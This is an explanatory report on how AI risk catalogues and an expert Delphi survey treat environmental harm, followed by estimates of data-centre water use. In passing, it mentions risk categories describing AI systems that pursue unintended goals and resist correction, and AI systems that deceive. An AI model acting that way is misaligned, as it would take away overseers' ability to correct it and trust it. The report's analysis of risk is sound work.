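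Even a broad list of AI risks can omit environmental harm. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) presents a taxonomy built from Reddit comments, and its comparison with the MIT repository marks environmental harm as "not covered". The reliance on Reddit comments may explain the omission. People who become dependent on a chatbot or find deepfakes of themselves online know that AI is involved and can post about it, but people whose wells are running dry may not know that a data centre is one of the causes.

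Whether a list includes environmental harm can also depend on where its compilers live or whom they have in mind. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) includes environmental risks and discusses water specifically. It cites an estimate that nearly 230 million Africans face water scarcity, and warns that data centres could affect farming in drought-prone countries. A safety agenda for a region with plenty of rain could reasonably give water less space.

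### Lists of catastrophic risks

The best-known list of catastrophic AI risks comes from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sorted them into four categories by cause:

- malicious use, such as bioterrorism or mass surveillance
- an AI race, in which competition pushes companies and countries to deploy unsafe systems or hand over control to them
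- organisational risks, meaning accidents and leaks at the organisations that build and use AI
- rogue AIs, which pursue goals that people did not intend and can no longer correct

Damage to ecosystems isn't one of the four. The paper's introduction describes the four causes as intentional, "environmental/structural", accidental and internal, but "environmental" here refers to the competitive surroundings that drive the AI race. A reader searching for the word could easily mistake it for a reference to ecological harm.

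Hendrycks and colleagues looked for ways AI could have devastating consequences for vast numbers of people. For each category, they described how small, concrete problems might escalate into a catastrophe. Bioterrorism could clearly escalate, because a pathogen copies itself and one release can reach the whole world. A water shortage in one town doesn't spread to its neighbours in this way.

Their list includes slow harms, so slowness is unlikely to be why they left out environmental harm. Under the AI race, they discuss mass unemployment, growing dependence on AI systems and evolutionary pressures that could favour selfish AIs over a long period. Qiao and colleagues' report on frontier AI also has no environmental category among its five, although one covers effects on employment, education and independent thinking that accumulate over years. The other four are crime and misuse, false information,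 failures in critical systems, and catastrophic and existential risks.

Most harms on these lists come from what AI systems do, how people use them, or how people respond to them. Data-centre water use comes from running the computers, regardless of what the AI is used for. A list organised around the behaviour and uses of AI will therefore tend to leave out water use, even if its compilers take gradual harm seriously.

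Chin's paper on catastrophic AI risks is an exception because it includes environmental risk. He models each risk as a hazard, an event and a consequence. For environmental risk, the hazard is energy-intensive data centres, the event is a growing use of carbon-intensive energy, and the consequence is environmental harm. He notes that this "event" is a continuous process with no single trigger. He also calls the risk an externality, because many of the people it harms don't make, sell or use the product.

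Chin's list includes environmental risk because rising emissions could accelerate climate change, which may be catastrophic. This argument is harder to apply to water use. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever a power station emits it, but pumping an aquifer in Arizona doesn't affect the water supply in Ireland. A list of global catastrophic risks could therefore consistently include AI's emissions and leave out its water use.

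A German research project on the "systemic and existential risks" of AI, funded by the federal research ministry, also includes environmental harm. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) is an expert assessment prepared for the project. The project covers risks to society from both the development and the use of AI. This scope is wider than the EU's legal definition of systemic risk and includes the resources that developers consume.

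### The International AI Safety Reports

The *International AI Safety Report* is the clearest case of environmental harm being dropped from a major list. Governments started this series after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. The first version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), covered environmental risk and singled out water consumption as noteworthy.

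The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), listed "Risks to the environment" among its systemic risks. The section's key points concerned energy and greenhouse gases. The report described general-purpose AI as a "moderate but rapidly growing contributor" to global environmental impacts, and noted that some developers were struggling to meet their climate pledges because of it. It also warned that nobody had precise figures for the technology's energy use or emissions. Companies did not publish enough to show even how much data-centre capacity general-purpose AI used.

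The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), has no section on environmental harm. It is limited to "emerging risks", defined as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition was broader and, according to a footnote in the new one, "also addressed issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright". Under systemic risks, the new edition covers only labour markets and human autonomy.

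In his foreword, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, gives two reasons for narrowing its scope. The first is that evidence about frontier risks is especially uncertain, which makes careful analysis of them especially valuable. The second is that a narrower report would complement other work, including that of a new United Nations (UN) panel on AI. He says the decision followed extensive consultation.

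The 2026 report dropped environmental risk, but neither of Bengio's reasons concerns the size of the harm, so the omission does not mean that the experts reviewed the evidence and decided the risk was small. The same footnote lists bias and privacy among the subjects left out, and few people would take that to mean that AI no longer threatens privacy.

The boundary is also debatable by the report's own standard. The 2025 edition explained that recent gains in capability came largely from using far more computation, which takes more energy. If developers reach the frontier by building bigger data centres, their environmental effects arguably arise at the frontier too. Bengio and colleagues could answer, as with the EU's definition of systemic risk, that these effects come from the amount of computing and not from capability. Both positions are reasonable, and which is better depends on the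 report's purpose.

### The UN panel

The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), published in July 2026, includes the environment. The UN General Assembly established the 40-member panel in 2025, and Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. His other report, published five months earlier, had left the environment out.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* includes "Security, systems and environmental implications" among its seven domains of findings. The panel describes AI's environmental impacts as growing significantly and varying by place. It mentions increasing energy and water consumption, greenhouse gas emissions, electronic waste and pressure on critical mineral supplies, and says the harm falls disproportionately on the global South. It also warns that efficiency improvements may not reduce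 the total impact because of rebound effects, in which people use more of something as it becomes cheaper.

This coverage is brief. The panel's main conclusion in the same domain doesn't mention the environment. It concerns attacks, AI systems that diverge from human goals, and the speed of development. The panel says it chose some of the most pressing issues and did not try to cover every risk. It plans to issue short reports on particular subjects and gives AI and the environment as an example.

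The panel also lists areas where it cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions. One is the environment, because there is no standard way to measure and report AI's impacts from making the hardware to disposing of it. Another is the use of AI by terrorists and other private groups to make chemical or biological weapons. The panel finds that AI is lowering the expertise required, but that the extent of the risk is still poorly understood. Environmental harm is therefore not the only risk the panel included despite weak evidence.

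### The catalogues compared

| Catalogue | Purpose | How it sorts risks | Where environmental harm appears | Is water named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind taxonomy, 2021 | Map the harms of language models | Six areas | "Automation, Access, and Environmental Harms" | Yes |
| MIT AI Risk Repository (Slattery and colleagues) | Collect risks from published frameworks | By cause, and by seven domains | 6.6, "Environmental harm" | Not in the definition |
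| NIST generative AI profile, 2024 | Help organisations manage risks | Twelve risks, alphabetically | "Environmental Impacts" | Yes, in a suggested action |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Describe harms for a wide public | Nine types of harm | "Environmental" | Yes, as a specific harm |
| AI Impacts | Record worries other than existential risk | By topic | "Miscellaneous" | Yes |
| *Move Fast and Mend Things* | Follow harms that people discuss on Reddit | By topic | Nowhere | No |
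| Hendrycks and colleagues | Explain how AI could cause a catastrophe | Four causes | Nowhere | No |
| Chin | Model how catastrophic risks unfold | By type of risk, each with a causal pathway | "Environmental risk" | No; the pathway is carbon emissions |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | Summarise evidence on general-purpose AI | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks | "Risks to the environment" | Not in the key points |
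| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 edition | Summarise evidence on emerging frontier risks | Same three kinds | No section | No section |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Give governments a shared evidence base | Seven domains | "Security, systems and environmental implications" | Yes |
| Qiao and colleagues | Guide responses to frontier risks | Five areas of impact | No category | No category |

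### What an omission means

People who compile a broad catalogue of AI risks try to make it complete. Adding an entry takes little effort, and a missing entry is a gap that someone should fill. A list of catastrophic risks is useful only if it leaves most risks out, so its compilers choose those that could reach a very large scale by particular mechanisms. An ambulance service's list of life-threatening emergencies leaves out arthritis for much the same reason, although arthritis is common and painful.

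The absence of water from the second kind of list is some evidence against a global catastrophe from data-centre water use, because Hendrycks and colleagues were actively searching for ways that AI could devastate humanity and did not propose one involving water. It is not strong evidence, since they could have overlooked the risk. It is almost no evidence about whether a data centre could leave a particular town short of water, because they weren't looking for harms of that size.

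Inclusion in a list is also weak evidence that a risk is severe. The AI Impacts list includes someone's worry that they would no longer be at the forefront of knowledge, which poses little danger to the public. Its entry on electricity and water shows that people were concerned about data centres in 2023. Judging whether that concern was justified requires knowing how much water data centres use and how that affects the places that supply it.

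If a company based its checklist on the 2026 safety report, the checklist wouldn't include examining its water supply. A government couldn't choose its five most urgent problems using the MIT repository alone, because the repository doesn't rate severity.

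## How do experts rate environmental harm against other AI risks?

The MIT repository doesn't rate severity, but some of the researchers who run it have since asked experts to rate all 24 of its subdomains. Saeri and colleagues published the results in June 2026. Environmental harm was not among the five risks with the highest severity scores, but it was one of five that the experts gave more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took reasonable precautions. They gave it a 12% chance, the same as weapons and cyberattacks.

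This doesn't mean experts consider AI's water use as dangerous as AI-made bioweapons. Only 34 people rated environmental harm, the definition they used doesn't mention water, and a large enough financial loss counted as a catastrophe by itself.

### How the survey worked

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same survey several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to the most senior expert. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Before revising their answers, the experts could see charts of the panel's ratings, other panelists' comments and AI-written summaries of those comments. Of the 272 experts who took part, 214 completed every round.

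To qualify for the panel, people needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as at an AI lab or a policy think tank, or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk, so a hydrologist who had never worked on AI would not have qualified. The experts came from 37 countries, but 79% were from North America or Europe, and only two gave their region as Africa.

Each expert rated only the risks they had expertise in, under two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices without adding precautions specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. For each scenario, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

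MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an interactive chart from the research group behind the study, explains how these answers become a score out of 5. The levels count from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and the score is their average, weighted by probability. Suppose an expert gives 20% to negligible harm, 30% to minor, 30% to substantial, 15% to severe and 5% to catastrophic:

(0.20 × 1) + (0.30 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.15 × 4) + (0.05 × 5) = 2.55

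Each step up the scale adds the same amount to the score. Moving ten percentage points from "negligible" to "minor" raises the score by 0.1, as does moving ten from "severe" to "catastrophic", although the second change could involve vastly more deaths.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The scale covers ten areas of harm, including privacy and democratic norms. Saeri and colleagues adapted it from a 2023 framework by Hoffmann and Frase at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and from severity scales that Simon Mylius, one of the study's co-authors, published in 2024. The four areas below are the most relevant to water.

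| Level | People | Financial loss | Infrastructure | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most brief, local disruption | At most minor, reversible damage |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Moderate to significant local disruption | From moderate, mostly reversible damage to significant, partly reversible damage |
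| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Several towns lose services, or hospitals can't function | From major, long-term effects to severe damage to an ecosystem, such as endangering a species |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Regional to national collapse | From widespread ecosystem collapse to irreversible habitat damage, such as a species going extinct |
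| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Continental to global collapse | From devastation across a continent to global ecological collapse |

MIT FutureTech told experts to rate a risk that could cause several types of harm at the highest level that applied. An expert could therefore rate environmental harm as catastrophic based on a $100 billion loss alone, without expecting an ecological disaster on any continent.

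That financial threshold is low compared with the threshold for deaths. Dividing $100 billion by a million deaths gives $100,000 per death, compared with $20 million per casualty in California's law and at least $100 million in OpenAI's framework. A mainly financial harm can therefore reach the top level of this scale comparatively easily. The level's wording is also confusing, because it describes a loss of $100 billion or more as "economic collapse" when $100 billion is only about a thousandth of the world's annual output.

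One participant pointed out that the scale could count job losses as catastrophic even in a future where society as a whole was flourishing. If a million software engineers who each earned $100,000 lost their jobs for a year, they would lose $100 billion in total, which the scale would count as catastrophic. The scale counts the engineers' losses but doesn't subtract anyone else's gains. The same financial column also applies to environmental harm.

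Experts could also add up losses across the world and over time. Some commenters treat $20 billion a year as the catastrophic threshold, apparently because it adds up to $100 billion over five years, and one says AI scams already exceed that threshold. The Delphi scale can therefore include accumulative risks, which California's single-incident rule leaves out.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge many of these problems. They say the examples at each level may not be equally bad, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They first set the catastrophic threshold for financial loss at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial with six experts because some risks already cost more than that every year. The change left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion doesn't fit any level. They argue that comparing 24 very different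 risks requires a common scale, and that they used the best one they could find. They think agreeing on a better one would take a separate Delphi study.

### The ratings

The table shows the five risks with the highest severity scores under business as usual, followed by environmental harm. The percentages are the experts' average estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030.

| Risk | Experts in this field | Severity score | Business as usual (95% confidence interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
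|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 7% |
| Environmental harm | 34 | Outside the top five | 17% | 12% |

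"Dangerous capabilities" refers to AI systems that could cause mass harm through abilities such as deception or weapon design, whether or not anyone intends the harm. "Competitive dynamics" is the risk that companies or countries racing to develop AI will release unsafe systems.

The 17% for environmental harm and the 7% for false information come from PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, an article on a trade news site. The article misidentifies the experts' most common top concern, so it isn't wholly reliable. But its other catastrophe probabilities match the published ones, and 17% is plausible for a risk that falls to 12% with mitigations.

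Environmental harm has a higher chance of catastrophe than false information but ranks below it, outside the top five, because the severity score averages over all five levels. The two invented risks below show how this can happen.

| | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0% | 5% | 50% | 40% | 5% | 3.45 |
| Risk B | 10% | 25% | 30% | 15% | 20% | 3.10 |

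Risk A almost always does serious damage but is rarely catastrophic, while Risk B often does little harm but is four times as likely to be catastrophic. Someone who mainly wants to prevent the worst outcomes should worry more about Risk B, despite its lower score. Environmental harm may be more like Risk B than false information is. Experts may be less sure that it will do serious damage in the next five years, but more worried that it could be disastrous.

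The differences among the top five risks are too small to mean much. The first and fifth scores are only 0.05 apart on a five-point scale, and the confidence intervals for the chance of catastrophe overlap. The interval for environmental harm is probably wider, because fewer experts (34) rated it. If they disagreed about as much as the experts on the top five risks did, the interval would extend roughly 7 to 10 percentage points either side of 17%. On that estimate, the survey can't show whether environmental harm is more or less likely than competitive dynamics to cause a catastrophe.

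An average can also hide large disagreements. If 24 of the 34 experts put the chance of an environmental catastrophe at 3% and the other ten put it at 50%, the average would be about 17%, although no expert had given a figure close to that. Saeri and colleagues report that experts across the study disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. Their comments on environmental harm also varied. One expert considered it a top risk, while another expected only minor or moderate harm from companies that manage their energy use well, and severe harm only where environmental management was weak or absent.

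All 272 experts on the panel, including those with no expertise in environmental harm, could also pick up to three of the 24 risks as their top concerns.

| Top concern | Share of experts |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

Environmental harm isn't on this list, so no more than 21.6% of the experts chose it. The votes were widely spread. Even weapons and cyberattacks got only about twice the 12.5% that each risk would have received if everyone had picked three at random. The votes also don't measure severity directly. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among top concerns but twentieth by severity score.

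### Why precautions make less difference

The experts expected pragmatic mitigations to reduce the severity score of every risk by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. They expected the chance of catastrophe to fall by about ten percentage points for dangerous capabilities and nine for weapons and cyberattacks, but only five for environmental harm. As a result, environmental harm is level with weapons and cyberattacks at 12% after mitigations, although the experts considered weapons and cyberattacks more likely to be catastrophic without them.

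Saeri and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why some risks fell further than others. Experts may think those risks are easier to reduce, people may already be working on them, or the risks may have started higher and had further to fall. The last reason can't explain the difference between environmental harm and competitive dynamics, which started at 17% and 16.6%. Competitive dynamics fell to 7% while environmental harm fell only to 12%, so the experts on environmental harm were probably more doubtful that ordinary precautions would work. However, different people rated the two risks, and the survey described the mitigations only briefly, so the two groups may have imagined different policies.

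One expert expected large models and heavy data infrastructure to keep using energy and straining resources. That seems a good explanation for the smaller drop, because the usual safeguards for dangerous models don't reduce the electricity they need. Water use may be easier to reduce than energy use, because companies can often change how they cool a data centre. The 12% covers all environmental harm, so it may not be a good guide to how far precautions could reduce harm from water use.

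The two risks may also differ in expected harm despite their equal 12% figures, because the catastrophic level has no upper limit. It includes both a $100 billion loss and the extinction of humanity. A risk with a 12% chance of killing 2 million people would get the same rating as one with a 12% chance of killing 200 million, though their expected deaths are 240,000 and 24 million. A pandemic started with AI's help could spread around the world and far exceed the threshold, while it is much harder to see how environmental harm from data centres could do so within five years.

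### Is a 10% chance intolerable?

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's summary of its findings, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most established frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and require action. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), study co-author Neil Thompson says that nuclear power and aviation would not tolerate risks that large. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and all 24 stay above 5% even with mitigations.

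The argument is reasonable if the probabilities are roughly right. The Delphi figures are averages of people's beliefs, whereas engineers can base estimates for dams and aircraft on physical tests and records of past failures. Saeri and colleagues say in a footnote that 10% is a convenient reference level, not an objective threshold, and that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it. Environmental harm is only two percentage points above 10% after mitigations, so it could have fallen below that level if a few experts had answered differently.

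The results also don't mean that a catastrophe is almost certain, because the risks aren't independent. If they were, and each of 18 risks had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. But a bioweapon made with AI's help could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and a race between companies could make either more likely. MIT Sloan warns against combining the figures for this reason.

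### Who rated environmental harm, and what they rated

Thirty-four experts rated environmental harm, the fewest for any risk in the study. Lack of transparency in AI systems had the most raters, with 163. All 34 had named environmental harm as one of their fields, and people often specialise in a problem because they think it is important. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the ratings. They also think the whole panel may have been unusually worried about AI, since people who agree to answer surveys about AI risk tend to be. Only 20% of the 826 people they invited directly or through colleagues' nominations completed the survey.

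This applies to every risk in the study, so it doesn't necessarily make environmental harm look worse than the others. The people who rated dangerous capabilities had also chosen it as their field, but there were 120 of them, so a few people with extreme views would affect the average much less. Expertise also helps, since someone who has studied data centres should know more about their effects than a specialist in chatbots.

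The ratings are harder to apply to water, because the MIT definition of subdomain 6.6 that the experts saw doesn't mention it. One expert raised server cooling, but in a comment about who was vulnerable, not how severe the harm could be. The published ratings don't separate water from energy, so readers can't tell how much of the 17% comes from concern about water.

The 17% is an upper limit on the panel's estimate for water. Any catastrophe from water use would also be a catastrophe from environmental harm, so a consistent expert couldn't give water a higher probability than the whole category. But the figure for water could be very close to zero if the experts were thinking mainly about carbon emissions.

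Emissions could reach the financial threshold without any single disaster. If each tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage, emitting 100 million tonnes a year would eventually do $20 billion of damage for each year of emissions, or $100 billion for five years. Most of that damage would come after 2030, though, and the survey covered only harm before then. An expert who counted all the future damage from today's emissions might therefore give a much higher rating than one who counted only the damage before 2030.

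The five-year horizon probably lowered the rating in other ways, because it leaves out the effects of data centres that haven't been built yet and most of the later harm to an aquifer that takes decades to recover. Saeri and colleagues also suggest that experts may find it easier to imagine a security disaster reaching the top level than a gradual change doing so. Features of the study could therefore have made the rating for environmental harm either too low or too high.

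### How much of the harm comes from AI?

One participant wrote that environmental risk was already severe without AI, that AI adds a significant portion, and that current politics make it unlikely that anyone will deal with the problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) similarly says of AI risks in general that AI changes the speed and scale of existing dangers. This makes it hard to know whether an expert is rating the chance of an environmental catastrophe in which AI plays some part, or the chance of one that wouldn't happen without AI.

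Saeri and colleagues asked about harm from AI, but not how likely the same harm would be without it. "Business as usual" describes a world that has AI but no new precautions. A participant raised this problem when rating unequal performance across groups, using the example of a formula that estimates kidney function. The formula overestimates kidney function in some groups, so fewer of those patients receive transplants and more die waiting. The alternative might be an expensive blood test that many of them couldn't get. The participant wasn't sure whether to count all the deaths or only those that the alternative would prevent.

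The environmental ratings have the same ambiguity. Another expert rated finance and insurance as extremely vulnerable because natural disasters are changing too quickly for insurers' models. Climate change as a whole could cause that, but AI's emissions contribute only a small part of it. If that expert rated severity in the same way, the rating would include a lot of harm that would happen without AI.

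Natural disasters already cost the world more than $100 billion in a typical year. If every expert had counted all environmental losses, their average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe would have been close to 100%. The actual average of 17% suggests that most tried to count only AI's contribution, though perhaps in different ways. A better survey would ask for the probability with AI and the probability without it, and use the difference.

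### Forecasters give much lower numbers

Forecasting tournaments, in which people compete to make accurate predictions, have produced far lower estimates of AI catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues put these estimates at 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The panel's estimate of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the top of that range.

Part of the gap comes from the definitions. One of the tournaments counted a catastrophe only if about 800 million people died, whereas the Delphi threshold was a million deaths or a large financial loss. Many disasters could meet the Delphi threshold without coming close to the tournament's. Saeri and colleagues say their results are within an order of magnitude of estimates from forecasting platforms, citing a question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. But results within an order of magnitude can still differ by up to ten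 times. If the 17% estimate for environmental harm were ten times too high, the correct figure would be 1.7%.

The gap may also reflect who answered. Research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. Saeri and colleagues accept that their panel may be less well calibrated, meaning that events the panel calls 10% likely may not happen about 10% of the time. They chose specialists because they thought general forecasters wouldn't know enough to tell 24 technical risks apart. That is a fair reason to trust the panel's ordering of the risks more than its exact percentages. It helps less with environmental harm, because the forecasts they cite are about AI in general and can't be used to check that rating, which is based on 34 people.

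### Who is vulnerable, and who is responsible

The experts also rated how vulnerable different groups were to each risk, and how responsible each group was for dealing with it. They rated members of the public and users of AI as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks. They considered the companies that provide computing and data the least vulnerable, with a median of 2 out of 5 for most risks, though environmental harm was one of four exceptions. One expert said that conflicts over where to build data centres and who gets to use local resources can disrupt a company's plans, and thought that AI developers might respond by building elsewhere.

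The experts assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Across the study, they gave comparatively little to computing and data providers. That pattern doesn't fit water use well, because the company running a data centre usually has the most control over its cooling. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their category combined computing suppliers with data suppliers, although the two have different responsibilities.

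The sector ratings are also too broad to show who would suffer from a water shortage. The survey grouped agriculture with mining, construction and manufacturing, and experts generally gave that group low vulnerability ratings of 2 or 3 out of 5. A farm that shares an aquifer with a data centre could be far more vulnerable than the average business in the group.

### Where water use falls on the scale

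The Delphi experts didn't rate water use separately, but we can try to rate it using the scale's environmental column. The examples below are possible effects of taking water for a data centre.

| Effect | Likely environmental level |
|---|---|
| A large river loses a little water, which rain soon replaces | Negligible |
| A stream runs low during a drought, and some of its wildlife takes years to return | Minor |
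| Groundwater pumping permanently reduces an aquifer's storage capacity | Substantial |
| A spring dries up and the only population of a fish species dies out | Severe |
| Rivers and wetlands collapse across a continent | Catastrophic |

Most data centres today probably belong in the first two rows, since they either use sources with water to spare or add to a shortage without permanently damaging an ecosystem. Some in dry places could reach the third row if they rely on groundwater. The fourth row is possible where a rare species depends on a single spring, although farms and towns would usually be taking water from the same source. Present water use has no obvious way to reach the fifth row, because its effects stay within the river basins and aquifers that supply the data centres and their power stations.

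Harm from water use can rate higher in the other columns. If it left several towns without a water supply, the harm would be substantial in the infrastructure column even if the ecosystem recovered completely. The imaginary town's $500 million loss from replacing its water supply would count as severe, because it falls between $100 million and $10 billion.

The damage would have to reach $100 billion, the equivalent of 200 such towns, to count as a catastrophe. Spread over five years, that is $20 billion a year. If it costs $2 to replace a cubic metre of water (1,000 litres), AI would have to deprive other people of 10 billion cubic metres a year to do that much damage.

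## How much water does AI use?

Data centres in the United States, including those that don't run AI, consumed about 228 billion gallons of water in 2023, or 0.87 billion cubic metres. At $2 per cubic metre, replacing all of it would cost about $1.7 billion. More than 90% of the water evaporated at the power stations and reservoirs that supplied the data centres' electricity, and the rest at the data centres. AI probably accounted for between a quarter and a third of the total, and its share is growing.

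These figures come from a model, because nobody meters the whole industry. Other published figures for American data centres range from 17 billion to 3.4 trillion gallons a year. Most of this 200-fold range comes from whether a figure counts all the water taken from a river or only the water lost, and whether it includes the water used to generate electricity as well as the water used for cooling.

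### Where the water goes

Computer chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and water is a cheap way to remove it. *Answering your questions about data centers and water* (Trygve M., 2026), an explainer from the data organisation USAFacts, describes two main kinds of liquid cooling. An open-loop system exposes warm water to the air, where part of it evaporates and carries heat away, so the operator has to keep adding more. A closed-loop system recirculates the same water and cools it with chillers. It needs little water after the first filling, but the chillers use more electricity. Other data centres cool with air, or evaporate water only in hot weather.

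Electricity generation also uses water. Coal and nuclear plants, and many gas plants, make steam to turn a turbine and use cooling water to condense the steam. Hydroelectric dams lose water through evaporation from their reservoirs. Wind turbines and solar panels need almost no water.

AI uses water directly for cooling and indirectly for generating electricity. Making chips also takes water, but most of the totals below leave it out. Direct and indirect use may draw on rivers hundreds of miles apart and be controlled by different companies. In research described in the Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026), Guidi and Dominici at Harvard therefore analyse them separately.

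### Working it out for one data centre

The basic formula for a data centre's water consumption is:

water consumed = (energy × on-site intensity) + (energy × grid intensity)

On-site intensity is the number of litres of water a data centre consumes for each kilowatt-hour (kWh) of electricity. The industry calls it water usage effectiveness, and a lower number is better. A brief from the Pacific Institute, a water research group, gives an average of 0.36 litres per kWh for American data centres in 2023 and about 1.8 for those that specialise in AI (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026, *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?*).

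Grid intensity is the water that power stations and reservoirs lose for each kWh they supply. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2024), the source of most American figures, estimates an average of 4.52 litres per kWh across data centre locations.

EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, uses a 150-megawatt data centre as an example. Running constantly, it would use 3.6 million kWh a day. At 0.36 litres per kWh, it would consume 1.3 million litres of water a day on site, or about 340,000 gallons. Generating its electricity would consume another 16.3 million litres a day, or 4.3 million gallons, at power stations and reservoirs, based on 4.52 litres per kWh.

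The table compares this case with three variations. The closed-loop row assumes that the chillers raise electricity use by 10%.

| 150-megawatt data centre | On site, gallons a day | Electricity, gallons a day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average American cooling | 340,000 | 4.3 million | 4.6 million |
| Average for AI data centres | 1.7 million | 4.3 million | 6.0 million |
| Closed loop | Almost none | 4.7 million | 4.7 million |
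| Average cooling, only wind and solar power | 340,000 | Almost none | 340,000 |

The closed loop consumes less water on site than average cooling does, but slightly more in total. On these figures, it saves water overall only if it needs less than 8% extra electricity (0.36 ÷ 4.52). Compared with an AI data centre at 1.8 litres per kWh, that limit rises to 40%. A town with a poor water supply might prefer a closed loop in either case, because the extra evaporation would probably happen elsewhere.

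The formula counts only the electricity that goes to the computing equipment, which is how engineers calculate on-site intensity. The power station also supplies the cooling system and the lights, so if these added 20% to the electricity used, the indirect part would be 20% larger.

The figure of 1.8 litres per kWh deserves some caution. It comes from Xiao, Fuso Nerini and colleagues (2025), who modelled AI servers in the United States. Evaporating a litre of water removes about 0.67 kWh of heat, so a data centre that got rid of all its heat this way would lose about 1.5 litres per kWh. The 1.8 figure is therefore about right for a site that relies on evaporation almost all the time, but far too high for an AI data centre with a closed loop.

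### Withdrawal, consumption and peaks

Water withdrawal is all the water a user takes from a source, and water consumption is the part that doesn't return to it. Homes return most of their water through the sewers, while data centres that cool by evaporation return much less. Cooley and Shimabuku collected figures for 65 large data centres around the world. Among the 36 that reported both quantities, the median site consumed 74% of what it withdrew, compared with about 12% for American public water supplies as a whole.

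Sites also vary widely in size and cooling. Among the 65 sites, the smallest user withdrew 270 gallons a day and the largest 3.9 million. The median was 121,000, but a few heavy users raised the average to 436,000. An "average data centre" in a news story could therefore use about 3.6 times as much water as the median one.

Data centres can use far more water on hot days than their daily averages suggest, because they need more cooling. Cooley and Shimabuku report that demand on the busiest day can be 3 to 30 times the average. *The Power and Water Demand of Data Centers* (Ren, 2026), a set of slides for Vermont's legislature, gives ratios of about 6.5 and 30 for two sites. A data centre that averages 121,000 gallons a day would need nearly 800,000 on its peak day at the lower ratio and 3.6 million at the higher one. The utility has to build pipes and treatment plants large enough for that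 day, even if they are mostly unused for the rest of the year.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, estimate that American data centres could need between 697 million and 1.45 billion gallons a day of new water supply capacity by 2030 if their water intensity stays at its 2024 level. These figures reflect peak demand, so multiplying them by 365 would greatly overstate annual water use.

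### How much water does one prompt use?

Li, Ren and colleagues published the first widely quoted estimate for chatbots in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* in 2023. They calculated that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consumed half a litre of water for every 10 to 50 medium-length responses, or 10 to 50 millilitres each, depending on where and when it ran. This includes the water used to generate electricity. They also estimated that training GPT-3 evaporated 700,000 litres in data centres, a figure that the Environmental Law Institute's *AI’s Cooling Problem* repeats. Models and chips have changed so much that these numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

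Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops. The figures came from measurements in its own data centres and included idle machines and the electricity for cooling, which some earlier estimates had left out. Google also reported that the energy for a median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year.

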